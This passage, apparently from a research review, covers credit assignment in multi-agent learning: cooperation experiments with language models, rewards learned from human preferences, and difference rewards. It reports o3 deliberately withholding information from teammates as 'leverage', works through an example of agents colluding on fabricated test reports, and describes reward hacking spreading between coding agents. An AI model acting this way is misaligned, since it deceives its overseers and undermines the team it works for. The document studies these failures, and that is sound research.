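Helping is riskier in larger groups because the team wins its prize only if every member makes the correct final choice. At a query cost of 0.10, helping is worthwhile only if there is at least a 90% chance that all the others will help, so in a group of ten, each of the other nine would have to help about 98.8% of the time. Opus made the query in 90% of cases in groups of two but only 14.7% in groups of ten. Sol made it 96% of the time in groups of ten, but those groups succeeded in only 68.9% of games because a single mistake made the whole group fail.

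#### What the test leaves open

These experiments test already trained models that could read the payoffs in their instructions, not agents trained together. Agents trained together would have to discover the value of helping by trial and error, and noisy rewards or an idle partner might prevent that. A model that helps in these experiments even when doing so lowers its private payoff might also stop after enough training on that payoff.

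Malenfant did retrain the weights of some smaller models, but on other signals. One method had them imitate scripted examples of successful teamwork, and another gave most of its reward for matching a prescribed action. Such training can teach a model to help, but it cannot show whether the model would learn to free ride when helping lowers its reward.

### Better teamwork with almost no help

In another experiment, Malenfant used a program called GEPA to optimise the models' instructions instead of their weights. The model reviews records of its own games and their scores, then proposes better instructions. For Muse, this raised the team's success rate from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which Muse made the query fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

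The new instructions exploited the fact that the highest-value option was always unsafe, so an agent could choose the second-best option without needing a warning. The agents then kept their local rewards without losing any to queries, which raised the average score to 1.00 per agent, compared with 0.55 when both agents make the query and use the warnings correctly.

Muse's agents were idle because more queries would have lowered the surplus. GEPA maximised the average payoff of both agents, so neither gained at the other's expense. Someone who measured only how often the agents helped each other might have mistaken this for severe free riding.

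With the shortcut, however, Muse's agents had adapted to one setting and failed when it changed, like Qu and colleagues' idle cooks. When Malenfant kept the new instructions but made the hazard independent of the options' values, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%. It fell to zero when the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% of the first set of games and 100% of the second.

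GEPA found three sets of instructions for Opus, all of which reached 100% success in the original game. One set relied on queries and the other two relied on the shortcut. Only the set that relied on queries still worked in the changed games.

#### What CREDIT rewards

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards queries that improve the result instead of success alone. It proceeds in four steps.

1. It creates several versions of the same game in which everything the agents can see is identical but the unsafe options differ. With two agents, there are four versions, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all.
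2. It replays each version with the query and with the best local action in its place.
3. It subtracts the score without the query from the score with it. Both scores include the cost of the query and any local reward.
4. It takes the smallest difference across the four versions and gives credit only if this is positive.

Like a difference reward, this measures what one agent's action adds to the result, but it uses the worst case instead of the average.

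The rule can deny credit to a valuable query. Suppose both agents make the query and score an average of 0.55. If one skips it, the average falls to 0.20 when the uninformed partner guesses wrong and rises to 0.775 when the partner guesses right. The query adds 0.35 in the first case and subtracts 0.225 in the second, so it earns no credit, even though it would be worthwhile on average if both cases were equally likely.

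CREDIT therefore first trains the decision to query, the warning and the use of the warning separately, and its final score also rewards correct formatting and correct use of information. All three sets of instructions for Opus met the final stopping rule with no credit from the worst-case comparison, so their success is better evidence for training in stages and with varied hazards than for the credit formula.

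With CREDIT's instructions, Muse and Opus made the query every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B made the query in 99% of cases in the original game, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2%, mostly because the agents failed to pass on or use what they had learned.

The instructions also led to wasted effort. In the version where the lowest-valued option was always unsafe, the agents could safely choose the best-looking option without a warning. Opus still made the query every time, although the query never improved the result. With its original instructions, Opus almost never made the query and always succeeded.

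### Withholding help that costs nothing

Some language models fail to help even when helping is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of the same model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows which agent has each piece. Agents can request and send as much information as they like at no cost, and a sender keeps what it sends. The agents are instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

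A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished work immediately completes about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Across all eight models, which mostly date from 2025, general ability did not predict the group's performance.

To find out why, the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program answered every request, so the models only had to ask for information and submit their tasks. In the other, a program made the requests and the models had to decide whether to answer them.

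| Model | No automation | Program answers requests | Program makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |

The first three models could do the tasks when they received the information. Their low scores in the last column suggest that they withheld information from one another, but withholding does not fully explain the scores. In that condition, o3-mini answered 76.5% of requests but submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had everything it needed, so the test did not fully separate unwillingness from poor execution.

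The models' private notes are evidence that some withholding was deliberate. About 39% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

Withholding information saves an agent nothing, so it makes sense only if the agent has another aim, such as finishing ahead of its teammates, or wrongly expects to need the information for trading. When the experimenters hid the other agents' revenues, along with public messages and the agents' own earlier notes, GPT-5-mini completed 49% more tasks and o3 22% more, while Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer. Rivalry may have played a part for some models, but the experimenters hid too many things at once to establish this.

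When senders received a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3's total rose from 34 tasks to 100. The bonus did not reward submission, yet the share of ready tasks o3 submitted rose from 45% to 77%, while the share of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%. Telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and immediately submit finished tasks raised o3's total by 83% without any bonus. For GPT-5-mini, these instructions raised the total by 99%, compared with 75% for the bonus. If an agent does more when given a bonus, that is therefore weak evidence that a private incentive caused its idleness.

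## Team rewards learned from human preferences

The agents described so far learned from rewards that a program could calculate, such as points for a correct answer or a delivered onion. Many team tasks, such as writing a good research report or making a smooth handover between two robots, cannot be scored by a formula, but people can often say which of two attempts they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which attempts people will prefer, and the agents then train on its scores. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) extended this method from single agents to a team of one person and one robot, in which the person compares examples of their joint behaviour.

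### From comparisons to a reward

A judge sees two episodes, σ₁ and σ₂, and picks the better one. The reward model scores each step of an episode, and the sum of these scores is the episode's return, R(σ). The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, converts the two returns into the probability that the judge picks σ₁:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / [exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(σ₁) − R(σ₂)])).

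Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. If 88 out of 100 judges prefer one episode to another, the best-fitting difference in return is ln(88/12), or about 2. Only the difference matters, so returns of 3 and 1 fit as well as returns of 103 and 101.

The difference also depends on how consistently the judges choose. If 98 of the 100 had agreed, the difference would be about 3.9. If all 100 had agreed, there would be no best-fitting difference, because a larger one would always fit slightly better. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) therefore adds a term to its training formula that keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

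### Many ways to divide one total

Comparisons of whole episodes determine differences in the team's return, but not how to divide that return among the agents. Suppose agent 1's work adds 2 to the team's return and agent 2's work adds 1. The table shows three ways to divide the return, with agent 1's share first.

| Who works | Team return | By contribution | Equally | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
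| Both | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1.5 + 1.5 | 1 + 2 |
| Only agent 1 | 2 | 2 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 2 |
| Only agent 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 + 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

All three divisions of the reward predict that a judge will prefer "both work" to "only agent 1 works" 73% of the time, and to "only agent 2 works" 88% of the time. More comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot distinguish between them. In general, a trainer can add any quantity to one agent's reward and subtract it from the other's without changing the fit, even if the quantity varies from episode to episode.

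The division has no effect if every agent receives the total. Suppose instead that the trainer gives each agent only its own part, and each agent that works incurs a penalty of 0.6. If the division follows contributions, both agents work and the surplus is 1.8. Under the equal division, working adds only 0.5 to agent 2's part, which is less than the penalty, so agent 2 stops working and the surplus falls to 1.4. Under the swapped division, each agent's part depends only on what the other does, so neither works and the surplus is zero.

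The same ambiguity exists over time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a reward model that spreads its score over an episode and one that puts the whole score on the last step can fit the comparisons equally well. The second kind is harder to learn from, so they penalise sudden jumps in the predicted reward. The penalty raised the average score from −21.9 to −18.9 in a task where two agents direct each other to hidden targets, but made no difference in a version of Overcooked.

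*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem for single robots by updating the robot's policy with an advantage for a whole stretch of behaviour, the unit that the judge compared, instead of relying on scores for individual steps. This outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated robot tasks, but it doesn't help divide credit among several robots.

### Comparisons in which one agent slacks

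The individual parts are arbitrary, but the reward model can still learn from the data how much an agent's work adds to the total. In the example, agent 2 adds 3 − 2 = 1 when agent 1 is working. To learn this, the model needs comparisons between episodes in which both agents work and episodes in which only agent 1 does.

Suppose the data contain only episodes in which both agents work or neither does. The comparisons then show a difference of 3, but a reward model can fit them perfectly while attributing all 3 to agent 1's work. If the agents train on that model, agent 2's work adds nothing to the predicted return, so agent 2 learns to stop working if it alone receives even a tiny penalty for working. The team's true return then falls from 3 to 2, while the model still predicts 3.

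*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) explains the general problem in terms of features, the measurable properties of an episode. It estimates rewards from the differences in features between two episodes, so a feature that is the same in both cancels out. If a reviewer works equally hard in every recording, the comparisons contain no information about the value of its work.

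Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that examples of a Nash equilibrium alone are not enough to learn one, even approximately, but that the data are sufficient if they also cover every way a single agent could depart from that equilibrium. Their theorems apply to games in which each agent has its own reward and preference labels, which includes teams whose labels are all the same.

An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome, as with the two robots that had to lift a table together. Recordings of both robots standing still, and of each trying to lift alone, would satisfy the condition for the idle equilibrium without showing a successful lift.

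The theory was tested on two-agent teams trained in Overcooked on different mixtures of 960 recorded episodes. A program simulated the judges by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true returns.

| Two experts | One expert, one weaker agent | Two weaker agents | Two random agents | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 238.9 |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 221.8 |
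| 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 |

Replacing a third of the expert episodes with episodes in which one agent was weaker raised the score from 35.3 to 221.8. The team trained on the most expert play did worst, so a shortage of good examples cannot explain the failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn shortcuts, such as recognising experts by their usual opening moves.

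The benefit depended on the task. In a simpler game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, all four mixtures led to scores of about −21. The Overcooked teams also relied on a second term in their objective, which rewarded actions that were common in the recordings. Without it, they scored zero even with the most varied data, so the learned reward alone was not enough to train them.

### What judges notice about effort

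Judges usually see the team's result and some of its activity, but not the effort behind them. Suppose a reviewing agent can either check each code submission or approve it unread, and 10% of submissions contain an error that only a check would catch. If the reward model scores working code 2 points higher than broken code, checking raises the expected reward by 0.2 points. Effort that judges can't see can therefore still raise the reward by improving the result. But 90% of checks change nothing a judge could see, so the agent needs many attempts to learn the value of checking.

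A reward model learned from human preferences can reward visible activity more than useful work. If judges slightly prefer teams that appear to discuss their code, the model may add 0.5 for a long review comment, whether or not the reviewer has read the code. An agent whose token budget allows it to either write a long comment or check the code, but not both, would learn to write the comment.

Judges also tend not to see what resources the work used. Suppose the check uses tokens worth 0.3 on the same scale. The check then lowers the team surplus by 0.1, but training encourages it anyway because the reward model leaves out token use. This leads to too much effort, the opposite of free riding.

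The trainer could subtract 0.3 from the reviewer's reward for running the check, but the right penalty depends on the scale of the learned reward. If the judges had agreed 98% of the time instead of 88%, working code would earn 3.9 more than broken code, and the check would be worth 0.39. A penalty of 0.3 would no longer deter the reviewer from running it, even though the code and the price of tokens were the same. One solution is for the trainer to show judges what each team spent along with its work, so that their choices reflect how much spending a better result justifies.

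These examples follow from the formula and the assumed numbers, and no one has tested them directly with human judges. Bui and colleagues noted in 2025 that multi-agent learning had no datasets of human-labelled comparisons, and most of the experiments below use programs or language models as judges.

### One flaw, many agents

When every agent receives the whole learned reward, an error in the reward model affects all of them. If the agents also have private costs, they are again playing a potential game, but the potential is now the learned reward minus their costs. Their incentives are therefore compatible with one another but may still differ from what people want.

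Suppose a coding agent can invent a report of successful tests and a reviewing agent can falsely confirm it. Together, the two false statements add 1 to the learned reward, while either alone adds nothing. Each statement carries a penalty of 0.6 for the agent that makes it. If both agents receive the full reward, each gains 0.4 by taking part when the other does, so the deception is an equilibrium. Dividing the reward equally would stop the deception, because each agent would then lose 0.1 by taking part. It would also discourage honest work with the same rewards and penalties just as much.

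Experiments with a single model show that training can exploit learned judges even when there are several. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems. The reward was based on how confidently four evaluators, including the model itself, answered "Yes" when asked to judge its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, but with more training it fell while the evaluators' average score kept rising.

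In a team, an exploit can also spread from one agent to another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that agents based on small open-weight models led stronger models to exploit flaws in the scoring of coding tasks. The strategy spread through code, shared memory and written plans. Coordinating agents sometimes favoured agents that used the strategy, even when the coordinators did not adopt it themselves.

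### A separate judge for each agent

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents MAGPIE, a method that collects more information by giving each agent its own judge.

1. Each judge compares pairs of short recordings and picks the one in which its agent contributed more to the team's goal.
2. A separate Bradley–Terry model for each agent learns that agent's reward from these choices.
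3. The program adds the individual rewards together, and the agents train on the sum.
4. The judges compare new recordings as the agents improve, and the program updates the reward models.

The comparisons now determine how each agent's reward varies, so the trainer can no longer shift credit between agents without affecting the fit to the comparisons. The judges provide a more detailed picture of the team's performance, but every agent still trains on the total reward, so the agents' incentives remain those of a shared reward.

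Mu and colleagues prove that a simplified version, which changes one agent's policy at a time whenever that agent's judge approves, ends at a Nash equilibrium. They assume that a judge approves of a change exactly when it raises the team's expected return, which rules out judges who reward busywork. The procedure can also get stuck. If both table-lifting robots are standing still, neither judge would approve of one robot lifting alone.

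Another theorem bounds the harm from imperfect reward models. If each of n models is wrong by at most e at every step, no agent can gain more than 2ne/(1 − γ) by changing only its own policy, where γ is the weight on a reward one step later. For three agents with γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 6. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the team because each added reward model has its own error.

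MAGPIE's main test in an industrial setting was a simulated phone factory with three agents, each of which chose the speed of one production stage. The team's reward rose by 0.5 for each finished phone and fell by 1 for each phone that overflowed a storage buffer and by 0.02 for each unit of energy used. All the agents shared the full energy penalty, so none was penalized individually for running its machine faster. Agents trained with MAGPIE achieved about the same return as agents trained on the true reward, and they also came close in three simpler games.

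MAGPIE outperformed a method with a single reward model for the whole team, but the test conditions favoured MAGPIE. The judges were programs with hand-written rules for each role. Whenever their preferences conflicted, the experimenters gave the single reward model a random label to simulate the confusion of a person judging a whole team. The result shows that random labels do harm, but not that people can judge individual agents more reliably than teams. Judging each agent would also take people some time, since MAGPIE used 300 comparisons per agent in each round of feedback.

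### Language models that rank contributions

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the judge. In its Two-Switch game, two agents have to press two switches to open a door, and both earn 1 whenever either agent presses a switch. If one agent learns to press switches first, the other may stay idle while its partner presses both, so the partner has to walk further and the team takes longer. This is not free riding, because pressing a switch carries no individual penalty for the idle agent to avoid.

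The language model ranks the situations before and after an agent's action from that agent's point of view. A scoring network learns from these rankings, and the agent's reward is the rise in the network's score. An agent therefore earns a reward for moving towards a useful switch and loses it by moving away again. It earns nothing for standing still, even if its partner makes progress.

The prompt instructs the language model to assume that the partner will take the best action for the team. This could help agents escape a bad equilibrium. For example, even if both robots are idle, a judge that assumes one will lift its end of the table will favour the other lifting too.

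With rankings from GPT-4o, the agents reached the best possible score in Two-Switch within 250,000 training steps, faster than agents trained on the team reward alone or on the team reward plus simple individual rewards. Two value-decomposition methods learned little in that time but improved much faster after a few hundred thousand more steps, so the experiment is clearer evidence that the rankings speed up learning than that they improve the final result. With the small 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the judge instead, ranking each pair only once produced too many mistakes to train a useful policy in this game.

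### Comments during training

A person watching a team can often give more detailed feedback than which episode was better. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pauses training up to five times so that a person can watch the agents and comment. If the person says that the red chef should fetch the onion, a language model assigns the comment to that agent and turns it into a reward for being close to the onion. The program adds this reward to the existing task reward, then increases its weight if the team does better on the original task and reduces it if not.

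The table shows average scores in a version of Overcooked in which three chefs work in a divided kitchen. The team earns 200 points for delivering the right salad and loses 50 for a wrong one.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 27.4 |
| Comments only at the start | 43.1 |
| Comments throughout, without assigning them to agents | 45.3 |
| Comments assigned to agents, with no adjustment of weights | 68.7 |
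| Hand-written individual rewards for picking up or chopping food | 94.9 |
| Full method | 102.7 |

Comments made after watching the agents helped far more than instructions given in advance. But hand-written individual rewards came close to the full method, so the benefit may come largely from simply rewarding individual work. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues elsewhere report a score of 164.8 for their method on the same task and don't explain the difference.

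The weights protect the team from useless advice. When the experimenters supplied comments that wrongly praised the team and suggested no improvements, the team did only slightly worse than with the task reward alone. This protection requires a reliable task reward to check against, which is missing when preferences are the only source of reward. Without that check, a chef could collect the reward for being near the onion without ever picking it up.

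Replacing the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can watch video, brought little benefit. The model gave vague advice, such as telling the agents to improve coordination, whereas a person had noticed that they were using the wrong ingredients.

### Learning without a reward model

Bui and colleagues leave out the separate reward model and learn Q-values, the estimates of future reward introduced earlier, directly from comparisons of whole-team episodes. They write the reward for a joint action a in situation s as

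r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × V(s′),

where V(s′) is the expected value of the next situation. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula lets the program fit Q to the judges' choices. The team's Q-value is a weighted sum of one part per agent, as in value decomposition. The designers choose this form in advance, so it narrows the possible divisions of credit by assumption instead of discovering the right one in the data.

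The tests of the method covered 19 battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with 2,000 labelled comparisons per battle. A simple rule labelled each comparison, preferring the episode that came from the better group of players. The table shows the percentage of battles won by teams of 5 and 20 units from the game's three armies.

| Army and team size | Copying preferred episodes | Each agent learns separately from team comparisons | Separate reward model | O-MAPL |
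|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 | 38.1% | 31.4% | 49.0% | 54.3% |
| Protoss, 20 | 39.8% | 35.4% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Terran, 5 | 27.5% | 26.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
| Terran, 20 | 13.1% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 23.0% |
| Zerg, 5 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| Zerg, 20 | 19.9% | 11.1% | 5.7% | 24.8% |

A separate reward model worked better than copying the preferred episodes in teams of five, but worse for all three armies in teams of 20. This may be because individual credit is harder to extract in larger teams, although larger battles also make other parts of learning harder. Agents that each treated the team's comparisons as judgements of their own play rarely did better than agents that copied the preferred episodes.

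When GPT-4o rather than the rule labelled the comparisons, O-MAPL won more often in 18 of the 19 battles. The rule labels a whole group of recordings as better or worse, so it can be wrong about a particular pair.

O-MAPL could still teach an agent to be idle. In its last stage, each agent learns to imitate its own recorded actions, with more weight on those that were part of a good joint action. The weight is the same for every member of the team, so if one unit stood still while its teammates made an excellent attack, training would reinforce standing still as strongly as attacking. Better recordings, in which all the units attack, can outweigh this, but only if the data include them. Bui and colleagues report win rates but do not measure how much each unit contributed.

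### A team graded by a weaker model

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a small 2026 experiment by Park, a Stanford student, studied how dividing a flawed reward affects a team's behaviour. Park trained three 8-billion-parameter language-model agents to write code together. A weaker 3-billion-parameter model read their conversation and code and gave a grade between 0 and 1, but had no access to the tests that determined whether the code worked.

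In the first set of teams, every agent received the team's full grade. In the second, the grader also scored each agent's contribution separately. The third used counterfactual credit, which measures how the team's grade changes when the program replaces one agent's contribution with a fresh attempt. The table shows results on 50 new problems, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Code that passed the tests | Average grade | Excess of grade over pass rate |
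|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 42% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Full grade to every agent | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Separate grade for each agent | 48% | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 60% | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Counterfactual credit produced the smallest excess. Separate grades produced a larger one, though no larger than giving everyone the full grade. The evidence that counterfactual credit makes grades more honest is stronger than the evidence that it improves code. The difference in excess between counterfactual credit and the full grade is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the difference in pass rates is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

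Weaker training might explain part of the effect. According to Park's description, the program multiplied the usual advantage by each agent's credit, and counterfactual credit is often much smaller than a full grade. With smaller updates, the agents would learn less about how to please the grader. They improved on the training problems almost as much as the teams that received the full grade, which counts against this explanation, but neither group was compared with an untrained team on the new problems.

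The grader rewarded visible teamwork, much as expected from the earlier example of the review comment. It gave failing code an average score of 0.61, not far below the 0.73 for working code. It gave 0.8 to one program that failed every test, partly because the team had "iteratively improved their code through discussion and peer review".

Park also tested for free riding by replacing one trained agent with the original, untrained model. The grade changed by 0.03 or less in every team, which Park interprets as a sign of little free riding. But replacing an idle agent would also leave the grade almost unchanged. The agents were not penalized for the tokens they used, so they had no private reason to free ride, but the test cannot show whether any of them had become idle for another reason.

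## Difference rewards: paying each agent its marginal contribution

Park's counterfactual credit compared a team's grade with the grade it would have earned after a fresh attempt by one agent. The idea is much older than language models. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer proposed rewarding each member of a large group of simple learning programs for the difference it made. They called this the "Wonderful Life Utility", after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what his town would have become without him. The usual name today is the difference reward.

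Agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where aᵢ is the agent's actual action, a₋ᵢ stands for its teammates' actions and dᵢ is a default action, such as doing nothing. The teammates' actions are the same in both terms. Suppose three agents search archives, and the team earns a point for each different document it finds. They find ten in total. One agent found five of these, but a teammate also found two of the five. Without that agent the team would have had seven documents, so the agent's difference reward is 3.

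### Why incentives stay the same

Suppose agent i switches from action aᵢ to action bᵢ while its teammates keep to theirs. Its difference reward changes by

[R(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] = R(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The default term does not depend on what agent i does, so it cancels when the agent compares its actions. Whatever default the trainer picks, the agent ranks its actions as it would if it received the whole shared reward. This also holds when the agent has a private cost, since the trainer subtracts the same cost from the difference reward as from the shared reward.

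If the trainer already copies the reward to every agent, the agents have no reason to free ride, so difference rewards have no free riding to correct. They also leave the equilibria unchanged, so the first best remains an equilibrium, but so do the bad outcomes. For example, when both table-lifting robots stand still, a robot that lifts alone gets a difference reward of −5 instead of 0, so neither starts.

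### What the subtraction removes

A difference reward reduces the noise that teammates' actions add to an agent's reward. In the earlier game of useful and harmful actions, the correlation between one agent's action and the shared reward was only 1/√n. If the default action adds nothing, the difference reward is the agent's own +1 or −1, regardless of what its teammates did.

Subtracting the default term does not bias policy gradient training. Let b be any quantity that does not depend on agent i's own action. Averaged over the agent's possible actions, its effect on the update is

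b × Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b × ∇ Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. An ordinary baseline has the same property, but it is one number for the whole situation and takes no account of what the teammates did in this particular attempt. The default term does.

Wolpert and Tumer compare the shared reward to stock options. Options give every employee a reason to raise the share price, but in a large company hardly anyone can tell how their own work affects it.

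Early tests of difference rewards showed large gains. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each choose a bin for one item, with the goal of filling as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents that learned from difference rewards came within one bin of the best known result in 72% of runs, while agents that learned from the team's reward never did. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave 100 to 1,000 agents a faulty measuring device each. Each agent decided whether to include its device in a group whose errors should cancel out, and agents with the team's reward again struggled to learn. Neither task had private costs, so better incentives cannot explain the gains.

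The subtraction does not always help. Suppose a team earns 1 if both agents work and 0 otherwise, and the default action is to stay idle. If agent 1 stayed idle, the team would earn 0, so agent 1's difference reward equals the shared reward and is just as noisy.

### Choosing the default

The default doesn't affect incentives, but it strongly affects noise. In the example of the two robots that push an object towards a target 15 units away, R = −(a₁ + a₂ − 15)²/2. Robot 1 pushes with its usual force of 5, while robot 2's force varies a little around 5. The table shows what robot 1 receives, before its private cost.

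| Robot 2's force | Shared reward | Difference reward, default force 0 | Default force 5 | Default force 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −18 | 42.5 | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | −12.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −8 | 32.5 | 0 | 10 |

Robot 1 does the same thing in every row, so all the variation within a column is noise. A default of 0 leaves as much noise as the shared reward has, and a default of 15 doubles it. A default equal to the robot's usual force removes the noise.

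Wolpert and Tumer similarly found that, in general and under mild approximations, the least noisy choice is to subtract the average reward over all the actions the agent might have taken. They call this version the "Aristocrat Utility". Suppose each agent works half the time in the task that needs both. If agent 2 idles, the reward is 0 whatever agent 1 does. Subtracting an ordinary baseline of 0.25 would still give agent 1 −0.25 for either action, while the Aristocrat Utility gives it 0. If agent 2 works, agent 1's Aristocrat Utility is 0.5 for working and −0.5 for idling.

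They tested defaults in a game in which each player chooses a night to visit a bar, and a night is a failure if too few or too many people come. A default of staying at home worked quite well, and a default of spreading one visit evenly over all seven nights quickly led to the best possible attendance. Neither the shared reward nor a default of coming every night worked well. But the difference reward takes less information to calculate when the default is staying at home, because it requires only the attendance on the player's own night, while the even spread requires the attendance on all seven.

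### Kinship with Groves and Clarke payments

Economists had used the same subtraction to make people report their preferences honestly. Groves's payments to company managers included a charge that a manager could not influence. Edward Clarke's 1971 version sets this charge so that each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose three agents want the same processor for an hour, and that hour is worth 10, 7 and 4 to their respective owners. The processor goes to the agent that reports 10, and its owner pays 7, the value the next agent could have obtained. The owner gains 3, which is the total value with that agent, 10, minus the total without it, 7. The other two agents do not change the outcome, so their owners pay nothing and gain nothing. Each owner's gain equals its agent's marginal contribution, and nobody can gain by misreporting.

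Wolpert and colleagues describe the difference reward with a "no action" default as essentially the Groves mechanism. The Groves mechanism is meant to elicit honest reports, but a trainer who can measure the team's reward doesn't need them and cares instead about how easily an agent can learn from its own reward. In Wolpert and colleagues' game about music formats, agents did much worse with the "no action" default that economists use than with another default. The counterfactuals also differ, since Clarke's rule uses the decision that would be best for the remaining participants, while a difference reward holds the teammates' actions fixed.

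### What the payments add up to

Difference rewards don't always add up to the team's output. The table shows four ways for two agents to produce an output of 10, with idleness as the default action. The last column gives the Shapley value, another way to measure each agent's contribution.

| How the team produces 10 | Difference rewards | Sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent adds 5 | 5 + 5 | 10 | 5 + 5 |
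| Both are essential, and both work | 10 + 10 | 20 | 5 + 5 |
| Either is enough, and both work | 0 + 0 | 0 | 5 + 5 |
| Either is enough, and only agent 1 works | 10 + 0 | 10 | 10 + 0 |

The zeros in the third row are the right signal, though they may look unfair. If one agent stopped, the team would still produce 10 and would save that agent's effort.

In the additive example from Holmström's theorem, where output is a₁ + a₂, each agent's difference reward is its own effort. Each agent therefore chooses the first-best effort of 1, and the payments add up to exactly the output. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only payments that depend on total output alone. To calculate a difference reward, the trainer must know what each agent did or be able to rerun the task without that agent.

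When the payments are numbers in a training program, their sum is unimportant. It matters when they are money. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform with a fixed budget B whose contributors decide whether to take part. The platform can see who takes part but does not know their costs. If S is the group that takes part and v(S) its value, contributor i receives

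B × [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S).

These payments stay within the budget as long as each contributor adds less value when more others take part. Contributor i gains by joining exactly when v(with i) × (1 − cᵢ/B) is greater than v(without i), where cᵢ is its cost and B is the budget. Therefore, whenever a contributor gains by joining or leaving the group S, the product of v(S) and (1 − cⱼ/B) for every member j rises, so the contributors eventually reach an equilibrium where none gains by switching. If no contributor's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, every such equilibrium yields at least 47% of the best value the platform could have bought had it known all the costs. No fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half of that value.

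### The Shapley value

An agent's Shapley value is the output it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. If both agents are essential, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 10, so each averages 5. If either alone is enough, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0, so each again averages 5. In any order, the additions sum to the whole output, so the Shapley values do too.

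Shapley values are attractive for dividing something scarce because they add up to the total being divided. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) proves that any rule that divides all of the output and guarantees an equilibrium without random choices, whatever the output function, must be a weighted form of the Shapley value. Rules based on marginal contributions also guarantee such an equilibrium, but their payments don't add up to the output.

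The guarantee does not hold for every use of Shapley values. Anagnostides and colleagues show that dividing their platform's budget in proportion to Shapley values can leave the contributors with no such equilibrium, so that someone always wants to join or leave. This may matter little for learning agents, because they also show that contributors who use standard "no-regret" learning methods achieve roughly half the best value on average under either rule, if individual costs are small.

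#### When Holmström's problem returns

Suppose two agents produce 2√(a₁a₂), so that neither can produce anything alone, and effort costs each agent aᵢ²/2. At the first best, both make an effort of 1 and the surplus is 1. With zero effort as the default, each agent's difference reward is the whole output, which makes the first best an equilibrium. If each agent instead receives its Shapley value, it gets half the output, which is the equal split that Holmström analysed. Both agents then reduce their effort to 1/2, and the surplus falls to 0.75, as in the additive example under an equal split.

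Shapley values can also cause too much effort. In the game where one worker is enough, success is worth 1 and each agent that works loses 0.4. An agent whose partner already works would receive 0.5 for working too, so both work and the surplus is 0.2 instead of the 0.6 that one worker would produce.

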